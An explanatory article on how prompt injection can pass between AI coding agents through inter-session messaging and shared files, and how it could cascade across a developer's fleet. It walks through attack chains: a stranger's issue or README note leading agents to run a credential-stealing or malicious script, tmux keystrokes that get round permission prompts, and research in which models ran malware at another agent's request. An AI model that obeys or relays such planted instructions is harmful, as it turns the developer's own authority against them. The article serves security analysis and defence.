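# Prompt injection through messages between AI coding agents, and how it spreads across a fleet

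## Coding agents, their messages and prompt injection

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and use a developer's accounts. Developers can run many agents at once, and some agents can now write to each other in plain language. Prompt injection is text from a source without authority that a model follows as an instruction, such as a line in a web page that the model treats as if its user had typed it. An agent that follows such text may pass the attacker's instruction to other agents in ordinary working messages, even when every program involved runs as designed.

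A coding agent works in a loop of gathering information, acting and checking the result, whereas a chatbot can only answer with text. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the model, when asked to fix failing tests, might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The result of each step goes back to the model as more text to read. Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal.

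The model requests tool use in the text it produces, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs those commands. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The difference matters for security because the harness applies its built-in rules every time, but the model may not always follow an instruction.

A session is one running instance of a coding agent, with its own conversation and permissions. Its context window is all the text the model reads before producing its next output, whatever its source. In Claude Code, this includes the conversation, opened files, command output, system instructions, a file of standing project instructions, and notes the agent saved earlier. A new session starts without the old conversation but reloads the standing instructions and saved notes.

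Before some actions, the harness shows a permission prompt and waits for a human to approve. In Claude Code's manual mode, the prompt appears before file edits and shell commands. But recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in "auto" mode, where a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky. The developer sees no prompt for the rest, so commands can run without a person reading them first.

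### Subagents, teammates and peers

Developers run several agents to work faster and to look at a problem from different sides. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* suggests three agents for reviewing one proposed code change, with security, performance and test coverage divided among them. It also suggests five agents for testing rival explanations of a bug, since a single agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking. A search through hundreds of files would crowd the main context window, so a developer may have another agent do the reading and return a summary. Running several agents costs more in model use, and the developer supervises each one less closely. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a single screen for background sessions, from which the developer steps in only when one needs attention.

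Agents that work side by side can stand in quite different relations to each other. A subagent works inside the session that started it. It has its own context window, does a delegated task and returns a result to its caller. (In Claude Code, subagents that the model has named can also message each other, so the reporting line is less strict than the basic picture suggests.)

A teammate is a full session in a supervised team. One session, the lead, starts the others, assigns tasks and combines their work. Teammates can message each other directly and may share a task list. Teammates' permission prompts appear in the lead's session, where the human answers them. Anthropic still labels these teams experimental and turns them off by default.

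A peer is an agent that can message another agent directly but is neither its user nor its supervisor. The developer starts each session separately, perhaps for unrelated jobs, and no agent directs the others. Claude Code gained messaging between such sessions in the first week of August 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains that the feature is on by default in versions that support it, and that the model can send a message without a request from the user, for example after a change that breaks something another session is building on. The message contains only text that the sending model wrote, without the sender's conversation history or files.

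A fleet is a set of agents that one person or organisation runs and that can reach each other through messages or shared files. Messages from peers, the other agents in the fleet, are the hardest to handle. A coding agent loses little by refusing every command in a web page, but a peer's message is meant to change what the receiver does. If one session reports that a database column has a new name, the receiver should update its code, and messaging would be useless if receivers ignored all such reports. So the receiving model has to give a peer's message more weight than a web page and less than its user's instructions, and it has to judge how much.

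### Instructions and data in one stream

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes two forms by the attacker's relation to the victim. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user of the application. For example, a company's chatbot runs on a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) notes that some of these prompts have held passwords and access keys. A hostile user types text meant to override the instructions or extract the secrets. This form matters less for a coding agent on a developer's own machine, because the user there has the most to lose from an attack.

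In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the application will read later, and the user is the victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. A coding agent could read such instructions in a project's documentation, a bug report or the output of a command.

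The post's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database code into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the data separate so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. David C argues that language models offer nowhere to apply such a fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that operation distinguishes an instruction from a quotation.

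Harnesses use special markers to show where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority. However, these labels reach the model in the same stream as everything else. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much the labels count. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. They then gave four models text that was written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output. Across the four models, the classifier assigned this text an average probability of between 76% and 88% of being the user's, which shows that the style of the text outweighed its label.

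This internal reading also correlated with the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the command registered least strongly as the user's words, and 70% where it registered most strongly.

The same paper's internal measurements cover only four models of moderate size, from 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep sources apart better. Standard injections also mostly failed. In a test of six OpenAI models from 2025, five followed a fake user command in a web page in at most 2% of attempts, and the weakest did so in 26%. Success rose to between 56% and 70% when the researchers added text that imitated a source the models trust more. Ye and colleagues infer that current models mostly recognise familiar attacks and do not reliably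 identify where text came from. If that is right, resistance to well-known attacks is weak evidence of how models would handle messages between agents, which look like normal work and were not included in any of these experiments.

A source label is therefore evidence the model can use, often good evidence, but it cannot block an injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that labels, separators and written warnings are sound engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem and qualifies that goal with "if attainable".

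Claude Code uses both kinds of protection for peer messages. The harness labels these messages as coming from another session and instructs the receiving model never to change its configuration because a peer asked. The label and the instruction are text, so their effect depends on how the model responds to them. The harness also does not accept a peer's message as the user's answer to a permission prompt, and this rule applies however the model interprets the message.

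### What the attacker can do

The attacker in this setting usually has little access. They cannot log in to the developer's machine or alter the harness, and they cannot send a peer message themselves, because the local message channel is closed even to other users of the same computer. They can place text where one agent will read it, in a code repository, in an issue (a public bug report or request attached to a project), or on a web page. Agents that already have access must carry out the rest of the attack.

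Suppose a developer has three sessions open. One sorts new issues for an open-source project, another edits the payments code, and the third prepares a release. A stranger files an issue containing an instruction aimed at any agent that reads it. The first session opens the issue, as its task requires, and follows the instruction. It is now a compromised agent, meaning one that is following an attacker's instructions, though its software may be intact. The attacker doesn't need to know that the other two sessions exist, because Claude Code gives the model one tool that lists the sessions it can reach and another that sends them messages. The payments session then receives a message in the usual form, about the same project, from another session on the same machine.

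Security engineers call part of this problem a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Messaging puts two deputies in a row, and the second never sees the stranger's text in its original setting. The label on the message is accurate, since the message did come from the developer's other session, but it leaves out the issue that session had read a minute earlier. The message therefore lacks provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from, including the sources before its last sender. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. The receiving session cannot apply this rule because the label identifies the developer's session as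 the source, not the stranger who wrote the issue.

A bad message doesn't always come from an attacker. An agent may mistakenly report that a failed migration has finished, or recommend a command that deletes the wrong directory, and the receiver may do just as much damage by believing it. The receiver may see no difference between a mistake and an attack. But a mistake is unplanned, so it is as likely to cause an obvious failure as a hidden one, and it has no built-in request to pass it on. An attacker can choose wording that gets past the checks, revise it after a failure, and tell the receiver to forward it. Checking claims against the files catches many mistakes, but it does much less against an instruction that contains no false claim, such as a request to run a particular script.

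### Four conditions for a cascade

One passage of an instruction from an agent to the next is a hop. A cascade is a chain of hops in which the agents that act on an instruction also pass it on, a pattern that the paper Prompt Infection was already studying in 2024. For a cascade to form and last, four things have to happen:

1. The message arrives: a channel exists, and neither the harness nor a setting holds the message back.
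2. The receiving agent acts on it.
3. That agent passes the instruction on to others.
4. The instruction outlasts the session, in a file or a saved note that a later session will read.

Reports of attacks sometimes confuse an instruction's reach with its adoption. An instruction has reach when it arrives at another agent, and it is adopted only if that agent acts on it. A message that arrives in fifty sessions without any agent acting on it has wide reach and no adoption.

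The first three conditions must hold at every hop, so their probabilities multiply. In an invented example, nine in ten messages arrive, agents act on one in five of those, and half of the agents that act pass the instruction on, so each message has a 9% chance of producing another sender. Driving any one of the three probabilities close to zero ends the chain. But if a compromised agent writes to many peers, even a modest chance per message can be enough to keep the chain going.

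Brodt and colleagues describe a comparable sequence for attacks on language-model applications in general. Their seven stages include initial access, persistence and lateral movement, which means spreading from one system to others. Of the 36 studies and incidents they cover, at least 21 passed through four or more stages according to their abstract, but 15 according to their introduction. Either figure shows that multi-stage attacks are not just hypothetical, though an attack can pass through four stages without spreading between agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists three "production incidents", one of which is the spread of malicious intent from one compromised subagent through a whole network, but describes only what such an agent can do and names no event.

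Unlike the other conditions, the fourth isn't needed for a cascade to run its course within an afternoon, but without it, closing every session would end the attack. If an agent has written the instruction into the project's standing instructions or its saved notes, a session that starts the next morning loads it without receiving a message. There is little research on this. Among the 116 papers that Chu reviewed, up to April 2026, no benchmark tested attacks that build up across sessions.

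## How a message gets from one coding agent to another

MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* (2026) reported that developers had passed findings between Claude Code sessions by copying text from one terminal window to another, until a new messaging feature made this unnecessary in August 2026. When developers copied the text themselves, they could read it before the second agent received it, but the new feature sends the text directly. Auto mode became the default permission mode in the same week, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), so developers also see fewer requests to approve what the receiving agent does next.

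### One message through Claude Code

Suppose one session is working on the payments code while another finishes a database migration that adds a column the payments code will need. The model in the second session can decide to warn the first, or the developer can ask it to. Either way, the model writes the message, and Claude Code doesn't ask the developer to approve it if the receiving session is on the same machine.

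The sending model first uses a tool called `ListAgents` to find the receiver. Each session registers itself in files on disk, and Claude Code reads those files to build the list. The list covers subagents, teammates and the developer's other local sessions, including background ones. If the session is connected to Remote Control, Anthropic's service for reaching a session from another device, the list also includes cloud sessions and sessions on the developer's other machines. Local sessions can find each other only if they can read the same files. According to Anthropic, a session inside a container (an isolated environment with its own file system) therefore can't reach one outside it.

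The model then calls `SendMessage` with the receiver's name and the text. If several sessions share the name, the model adds a short identifier from the list. Claude Code refuses some messages at this point, such as messages that are too long, messages that a session addresses to itself, and replies to an address where an unexpected process is listening.

On macOS and Linux, each session receives messages through a socket, a local connection point that it opens. On Windows, it uses an equivalent called a named pipe. These local messages never pass through Anthropic's servers, but messages to the cloud or another machine do. The operating system lets only the developer's own account use the socket. On Windows, a connecting program must first present a key that only that account can read.

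When the text reaches the payments session, the harness there applies that session's rules for delivering, holding or refusing messages. If the harness delivers the message during a turn (the model's work from one prompt until it stops), the model reads it between two tool calls. If the session is idle, Claude Code starts a new turn with the delivered message, much as if the user had typed a prompt. An attacker's message can therefore make an idle session start working again while the developer is away.

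The receiving model gets the message text, the sender's name and a reply address, but none of the sender's conversation or files. In Anthropic's example, the sender reports that a migration has finished, gives the new column's name and adds that it is now safe to rebase, which means moving one's own changes on top of the latest shared code. The receiver cannot tell from this whether the sender checked the shared code or repeated a stranger's comment. The immediate author may also be unclear, because a subagent's message arrives under the name of the subagent's session and only the text identifies the subagent.

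Commands in the text of a message don't run. If a message contains `/compact`, which shortens a conversation when a user types it, the receiver sees it as ordinary text. An `@` before a file name normally attaches the file, but it doesn't in a message from another agent. The receiving model can still open the file with its own tools if its permissions allow. Before version 2.1.251, an `@` mention did attach the file if the message started a new turn, so a sender could put a file's contents into the receiver's context window without the receiving model choosing to open it.

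By default, the developer sees less of the message than the model does. Claude Code displays one dim line with the sender's name and the start of the text, and the developer has to press a key to read the rest. Until version 2.1.247, it displayed the whole message. In Anthropic's example, the preview shows that the migration has finished but leaves out the second line, so a developer who reads only the preview would miss the advice to rebase, which the receiver may act on.

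A session can also start work in another without sending an ordinary message. A model can ask another session on the same machine for a one-time notice when that session next goes idle or exits. The notice can include a one-line status from the finished turn, and if the session that asked is idle, the notice starts a new turn there.

Anthropic has revised the feature and its documentation since September 2026. On 3 November, it announced that a message to a running background agent now arrives earlier, because Claude Code moves the agent's current command to the background instead of waiting for it to finish. Anthropic promised in the September documentation that a message never interrupts a running tool, but left this promise out of the November version. It now states that a message to an offline machine arrives once the machine reconnects, so closing a laptop only delays an instruction.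 A cloud session can receive a message from another machine but can't use `SendMessage` to answer it. From version 2.1.309, the developer can read a message in full while it is waiting for a busy model, which gives an attentive person a short chance to intervene.

### Other channels

Claude Code's agent teams use a mailbox in place of the socket. Each agent has an inbox file, and a sender's message is added to it as a new entry. *Teams and Multi-Process Collaboration*, an analysis of an earlier version of the source code, lists what an entry contains: the sender's name, the text, a timestamp, a marker for whether the recipient has read it, and optionally a short summary and a display colour. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks every entry against this format and removes any that don't fit. A well-formed entry that asks for something harmful still passes this check.

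When a teammate finishes its work, Claude Code automatically notifies the lead and includes the teammate's final answer. A compromised teammate's text can therefore reach the lead even if its model never sends a message. In the earlier version that *Teams and Multi-Process Collaboration* analysed, a separate coordinator mode delivered workers' results in the slot for user messages, inside a special tag. The coordinator's instructions included the warning "They look like user messages but they are not." This design relied on the model to respect a label, but Ye and colleagues found that models rely less on labels than on the style of the text.

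In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model that reviews actions also reviews the content of each message between agents before delivery, and a message it blocks never arrives. If an agent relays a claim that the user has approved something, the model treats the claim as untrusted. Anthropic describes this review on its page about teams, but refers to messages between agents generally. It doesn't mention the review on its page about messaging between separate sessions. Those sessions use the same `SendMessage` tool, so the review probably covers them, but Anthropic should say so because developers need to know this to decide how far to trust the feature.

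OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, organises messaging around a tree of agents. OpenAI describes a harness that gives the main agent tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. OpenAI says that in Codex itself, new agents start only when the user explicitly asks for them, and the user can open a running agent's thread to inspect it. At first, subagents could communicate only with their parent. *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a redesign that gave each agent a path as its address, like a file's location in nested folders, and tools to list other agents and write to them. The path shows an agent's place in the tree but not what the agent has read.

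OpenAI has a related feature, still in beta, for developers who build their own systems. OpenAI notes that all subagents in it share the same model and tools, so an attacker who has manipulated one agent gains few new powers by reaching another. Separate Claude Code sessions can have quite different permissions, so a message may carry an attack from a session that can only read issues to one that can publish a release.

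OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often use through chat applications, has a tool called `sessions_send` that sends a message from one session to another. The sender can wait for an answer or carry on without one. In both the receiver's prompt and the transcript, OpenClaw marks the message as coming from another session and flags that the user didn't write it. The receiving agent is supposed to treat the message as data delivered by a tool. OpenClaw also bars these messages from sessions tied to a single chat thread, so that agents' messages don't appear in a conversation between people. These precautions are sensible, but the main one is again a label, which works only if the model follows it.

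Developers built their own channels before the vendors did, and still use them to connect agents from different companies. *claude-peers-mcp* is a community tool that runs a small message server, or broker, on the developer's machine. A sending session passes its text to the broker, which accepts only programs that hold a secret token, and the system then tries to push the message into the receiving session. Its developers estimate that Claude Code loses 30–50% of pushed messages, so they added two fallbacks. The system inserts a missed message before the result of a later tool call, and it also checks the broker for new messages every 30 seconds. These fallbacks make delivery more reliable for all messages, including an attacker's. The first also places a peer's message where the model receives tool output.

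With one call, the tool can also broadcast a message to every session in a chosen scope, from a single directory to the whole local network. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-peers-mcp* (2026), an audit of a package built on the original version of the tool, found no warning to the receiver against obeying instructions in peers' messages and no filtering of their content. It also noted that the package's instructions encourage users to run Claude Code with permission checks off. Together, these weaknesses are much worse than either alone, because only the receiver's model is left to refuse a bad request.

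Other tools differ mainly in how they deliver the text. Repowire's *Mesh network for AI coding agents* names sessions that are already open and passes messages between them. *agmsg* connects Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and other agents through one shared database file, and is advertised as leaving "no human in the middle". Agents that can't receive a push have to check the database themselves, which changes when the model reads an instruction but not its content. Codex does this between turns by default.

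The crudest method is to type into another agent's terminal. *Working with multiple coding agents* recommends tmux, a program that manages several terminals and can send keystrokes to any of them. The receiving harness can't distinguish these keystrokes from a person's, so the text arrives as the user's own prompt, without a label. The sending agent could also run commands such as `/compact` or answer a permission prompt, which would get around the rule that a peer can't give the user's approval.

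In the table, a dash marks a point that remains open.

| Channel | Who may send | How the sender is identified | Size and rate limits | Does a person see the full text? | Is content checked? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code, separate sessions | The developer's other sessions, and scripts under the same account | Session name and reply address | About a million characters on one machine; burst, repeat and queue limits | After expanding a one-line preview | Probably, in auto mode |
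| Claude Code, agent team | The lead and its teammates | Name that the lead assigned | None stated | By opening a teammate's transcript | Format always; the request itself in auto mode |
| Codex subagents | Agents in the same tree | Path in the tree | — | By opening an agent's thread | — |
| OpenClaw | Other sessions | Label that marks the message as not the user's | — | — | — |
| claude-peers | Sessions and programs with the token | Peer ID and optional name | 10 KB per message; 60 requests a minute | In a searchable message history | No check listed |
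| Keystrokes through tmux | Any program that can control the terminal | Not identified | None in the method itself | In the receiving terminal | No |

### Why the limits stop a loop but not a chain

Two agents can keep answering each other indefinitely, for example by exchanging thanks and acknowledgments, and each message starts another turn that the developer pays for. Claude Code has several limits that prevent this on a single machine. When a rapid burst of messages reaches the limit of the receiver's inbox, the sender's harness refuses to send more and suggests combining the rest into one message. The receiver's harness limits how often one sender can repeat itself, drops identical messages that arrive within a short time, and keeps at most 50 accepted messages waiting for the model. The loop ends once a message fails to arrive, because the other agent has nothing to answer.

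The harness also tells an interactive sender which limit caused its message to be dropped, and instructs the model not to resend it right away. *Cross-Session Messaging in Claude Code* dates this change to version 2.1.238. Earlier versions dropped such messages without telling the sender.

These limits count messages or compare texts at a single inbox, but an instruction moving along a chain may pass through each inbox only once. Suppose session A sends an instruction to B, which passes it to C, which passes it to D. Each receiver gets one message from one sender, so the rate limits don't apply and no queue fills up. The check for identical repeats doesn't help either, even if every agent forwards the same words, because the text is new to each inbox. If the instruction returns to a session that has already received it, the check will often still miss it, because it looks for an exact match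 and each sending model writes its own version of the message.

Branching also stays within the limits. In a hypothetical case where each compromised session sends one message to each of three sessions that the instruction hasn't reached, and all of them comply, the total grows from one session to 40 in three hops, and no session has sent more than three messages. With the broadcast function of claude-peers, a session would need fewer than three requests.

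Claude's desktop app comes closer to addressing the problem by limiting how many messages a session in its Code tab can send to other sessions before the user types again. This restricts branching, because messages to all recipients count toward the limit, and it brings a person back into the process. But Anthropic raised the limit from 10 to 20 messages on 9 November 2026, and the invented cascade above needs only three.

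Size limits offer even less protection, because a harmful instruction can fit in one sentence. Anthropic's cap of about a million characters allows a message longer than most novels, and the 10 KB limit in claude-peers still leaves room for well over a thousand words.

### Who sent it and what it asks for

Authentication establishes who sent a message, while content validation checks what the message asks for. Most of the security work in these channels goes into authentication, and some of it is thorough. clawtool, another program for connecting coding agents, digitally signs the messages it routes. The receiver can use the signature to verify that the holder of a particular key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. When claude-peers connects two machines, it encrypts the link and requires both ends to hold the same secret. Claude Code relies on the operating system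 to keep other accounts out.

The session that followed the instruction in a stranger's issue is a real session, and its message to the payments session comes under the developer's account, through the right socket and with the correct name. If the fleet used signatures, the session would sign with its own valid key. Every identity check would pass, correctly, because the developer's session did send the message. The stranger influenced that session earlier, when it read the issue, and the signature doesn't cover that step.

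The same gap appears inside a single session. A command that a session runs can post a message back to that session's own socket. Unless a setting directs otherwise, Claude Code delivers the message once it has verified that the process really is the session's child. On some systems it uses a secret token for this, which it gives to every command the session runs. Now suppose the command is a build script from a repository that a stranger contributed to. The verification succeeds, because the session did start the script, but it reveals nothing about who wrote the script's contents. (Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach, has settings that can keep them away from the socket.)

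Content validation has to judge the request itself, and of the channels in the table, only Claude Code in auto mode is known to attempt it. This is hard because a request to run a migration script can read exactly the same whether it began with the developer's plan or with a stranger's issue, so a reviewer that sees only the message may be unable to tell them apart. Authentication is still worth having, because without it the stranger could skip the first session and write to the payments session directly.

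## Why a message needs no software vulnerability

A classical exploit depends on a defect in a program. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a name and copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. If an attacker types something longer, the excess can overwrite neighbouring memory and make the computer run code the attacker chose. The program's developers never meant to allow this, and they can fix it by adding the missing length check and publishing a patch, after which that attack fails every time.

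A malicious message between agents can work without a software vulnerability. The sending session is allowed to send messages, and the receiving session is allowed to run commands, so the attacker only has to supply a reason to run a particular command. The receiving agent then uses its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf, and an engineer who investigates afterwards may find no faulty code to correct.

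### Hardy's compiler

Security engineers described this problem long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about the language features customers used. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, it had permission to write to the system directory that held its statistics file. The same directory held the company's billing records, and one day a customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output.

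The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. When the compiler requested access to the file, the operating system checked the compiler's rights and allowed the request. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, points out that the compiler had two sources of authority. It could write to the customer's directory on the customer's behalf and to the system directory on the company's behalf, but its request to open a file didn't indicate which authority it was using.

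Hardy subtitled the paper "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have given the compiler a reference to an output file instead of a file name. The customer could not have passed on a reference to the billing file without having one, so the compiler would not have needed to work out whose authority applied. Most systems instead rely on ambient authority, where a program names a file and the system checks only whether that program may use it.

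The story closely matches the case of two agents. The receiving session corresponds to the compiler, and its credentials to the billing file. The compromised session corresponds to the customer, and its message to the file name. The developer corresponds to Tymshare, and had a good reason to give the receiving session its authority.

Two agents are harder to protect than the compiler was. Tymshare's programmers could have made the compiler check the customer's own rights to any file they named. A plain-language message can ask for anything the receiver is able to do, so there is no single field to check. The compiler also ran for an identifiable customer, whereas a peer's message has no record of where its instructions came from.

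### Two sessions and one required step

Suppose a developer has one session updating a project's documentation and another deploying the software to the company's servers. The documentation session can read and edit files but can't reach the servers. The deployment session holds credentials, the secret keys that give access to them. An outside contributor has added a paragraph to the project's setup notes, and nobody reviewed it closely before accepting it. In it, the contributor describes a script in the repository as a required check before every release and asks readers to tell whoever deploys the software about it. The script actually copies the credentials to a server that the contributor controls.

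The documentation session reads the notes and tells the deployment session in a short, polite message that the check is now required. The deployment session then runs the script. The table shows the attack at each component.

| Component | What it was designed to do | Why it didn't fail by that standard |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| File-reading tool | Return the contents of a file | It returned the notes accurately, including the new paragraph |
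| Documentation session's model | Learn the project's procedures and tell other sessions about relevant changes | It found a procedure in the official notes and told the session it affected |
| Message channel | Carry text between the developer's sessions and keep outsiders out | Both sessions belonged to the developer |
| Receiving harness | Label the message with its sender and pass it to the model | The label was correct |
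| Deployment session's model | Take account of peers' reports about shared work | The report concerned its next task, and the notes confirmed it |
| Permission rules | Allow the kinds of command that the developer approved | The developer had approved scripts from this repository |
| Operating system | Run a program with the rights of the account that started it | The developer's account started the script |
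| Company's servers | Admit anyone who presents valid credentials | The contributor later presented valid credentials |

The entries for the two models are the most open to dispute, because companies train models to ignore instructions planted in files, and a critic could fairly say that both models failed. But this training only makes a model more likely to ignore such instructions, and no specification states which paragraphs of a setup file are procedures and which are attacks. Many real projects require running a script before release, and an honest contributor could have written the same paragraph about a harmless script. A reader of the notes and the message would have had to open the script to tell whether the models had made a mistake.

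The attack broke a rule that the developer would surely endorse, that a stranger's text must not determine how the deployment credentials are used. However, no component was responsible for enforcing that rule. Each one checked its own step, but the rule covers the whole route from the contributor's paragraph to the credentials. A stricter permission rule could have made the harness ask the developer before running the script, but the developer would have seen a request to run a script from their own repository, on the advice of their own session.

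### Do models obey other agents more readily?

The example assumes that the deployment session's model complies with the request. In work first released in July 2025, researchers tested this assumption by trying to make 18 models install malware that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and open models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3. Each agent under attack could run terminal commands and had a system prompt telling it to work efficiently and securely.

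The researchers delivered the malicious command by three routes. In direct injection, they typed it as the user. In poisoned retrieval, they hid it as tiny white text in a document that the agent would look up to answer an ordinary question. In the peer request, one agent retrieved the poisoned document and then called a second agent, which had access to the terminal. They tried six prompts on each model by each route, combining two wordings with three forms of the command, and classed a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked. The last column of the table adds up the individual attempts in their detailed results.

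| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Direct injection | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About three-quarters |
| Poisoned retrieval | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | Just under three-fifths |
| Peer request | 18 of 18 (100%) | About four-fifths |

The 100% therefore means that every model ran the malware in at least one of six attempts. With one of the six prompts, only half of the models ran it for another agent. Averaged over all the attempts, requests from another agent succeeded only slightly more often than direct ones, but the difference was large for some of the more resistant models. Claude Opus 4 ran the malware in two of six direct attempts, one of six through the document and five of six when another agent asked. Llama 4 refused all twelve direct and document attempts but complied with four of the six requests from another agent.

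Secondary accounts often say that 82% of models failed on peer requests, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the research. It can't describe the current set of 18 models, since 15 of 18 would be 83%, but it matches 14 of 17. All 18 models fail in the current version, so if the earlier count was 14 of 17, the three that had resisted must have either failed the later tests or been dropped. Much of the rise may come from the scoring rule, which counts a model as vulnerable after a single failure. If the earlier version used fewer prompts, the later one gave each model more chances to fail.

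The comparison between routes also has two problems. The second agent's system prompt said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so the agent that called it was more like a supervisor than a peer. The wording of the request also changed. The direct prompts and the hidden text were conspicuous, with odd spelling in one version and orders to disregard prior knowledge in the other. In a log the researchers published, the second agent received only the bare command, so it may have complied because the suspicious wording was gone, not because it trusted other agents. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Both are bad for a fleet, but they call for different remedies.

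The researchers concluded that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. Five models recognised the direct request as malicious and still ran the malware. When the researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that could only test the connection to a network address, the peer request failed on every model they tried, because the second agent passed on only the address. The peer request succeeded on all three models tested with a file-search tool that can also run commands. As with Hardy's compiler, the damage depended on what the deputy was authorised to do.

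All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. The results show that the effect can occur, but not how often it occurs in the agents developers use now.

### Friendly Fire and the first agent

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation, published Friendly Fire, an attack that someone could use to compromise the first agent. It targets coding agents while they check other people's code for security problems, a job that vendors recommend for them.

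The researchers took a copy of geopy, a widely used Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. One was a script that appeared to run standard security tools but also started a hidden malicious program. Another contained the source code of a harmless program with a matching name, so that the malicious program looked like the compiled version of that code. They then added a short note to the README, the file that introduces the project. The note recommended the script as a routine check. It contained no order to the agent and no attempt to override its instructions.

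When the researchers asked an agent to perform security testing on the project, it read the README, inspected the script, judged it safe and ran it without asking for approval. The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other models. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code and ran it anyway. The deployment session in the example might therefore not have been safe even if it had opened the script first.

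AI Now reports repeating the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. The attack requires Claude Code's auto mode or the equivalent in Codex. The Hacker News, a security news site, noted that users had to turn these modes on themselves. This requirement weakened for Claude Code in August, when auto mode became its default.

Friendly Fire ends when the malicious program starts, so it doesn't test whether an attack can spread to other agents. A program running under the developer's account could write to the developer's other local sessions without any help from the first model. But an attack doesn't need a malicious program to spread. In the two-session example, the first agent only has to accept what it reads and repeat it, which is less than Friendly Fire got all four models to do.

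### What a patch could do

AI Now argues that these flaws "cannot be remediated at the model level" because language models are inherently prone to prompt injection. The Hacker News says more broadly that "there is no patch to wait for" and advises developers to change how they work.

AI Now's evidence supports part of its claim. The same set of files worked against four models from two companies, so the weakness isn't limited to one faulty release. But four successes don't prove that the attack will work on every future model, and without a success rate, we can't tell whether it works less often on newer ones. Updates and safeguards do stop some attacks. AI Now mentions that Claude Code caught a blunt instruction to delete code, which the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, had planted in his own project.

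A model update can't provide the certainty of a length check, because a model has no separate place for instructions and data. An attacker can also try again. AI Now describes how someone could study a model's responses to find which parts of the attack look suspicious, then remove them one at a time. So the claim that a model update can't get prompt injection "remediated" is persuasive if the word means eliminated, but too strong if it means made less likely.

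The broader statement by The Hacker News is harder to defend, because a vendor can also change the harness. An update could require human approval before the harness runs any program from a downloaded repository, regardless of the model's assessment of the program. Developers would receive this like any other patch, and it would have interrupted Friendly Fire. AI Now objects that constant approvals defeat the purpose of automation and that tired people approve too much. These are serious drawbacks that might put vendors off such a patch, but they don't make it impossible. AI Now itself advises keeping untrusted data away from any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, which is also a change outside the model.

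*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an experiment on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents, that shows how a defence outside the agents' models can help. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a demonstration application for managing energy use, in which a supervising agent passed customers' requests to three specialised agents. Posing as an ordinary customer, the researchers got the supervisor to forward their instructions unchanged to the solar panel agent, which then filed a fraudulent refund ticket.

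The researchers found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. They had left its existing filter for prompt attacks turned off, and when they turned it on, it stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated. However, the report describes no attempt to rewrite the attacks to get past the filter, so the result is only weak evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who adapts.

### When there are real bugs as well

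Real attacks often do use software bugs, so a sceptic could argue that calling the problem a matter of authority understates vendors' responsibility. According to AI Now, Anthropic issued three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files. Researchers also found flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. The Hacker News cites TrustFall, a May 2026 attack in which a malicious repository could run code through Claude Code and three other coding agents after a single click.

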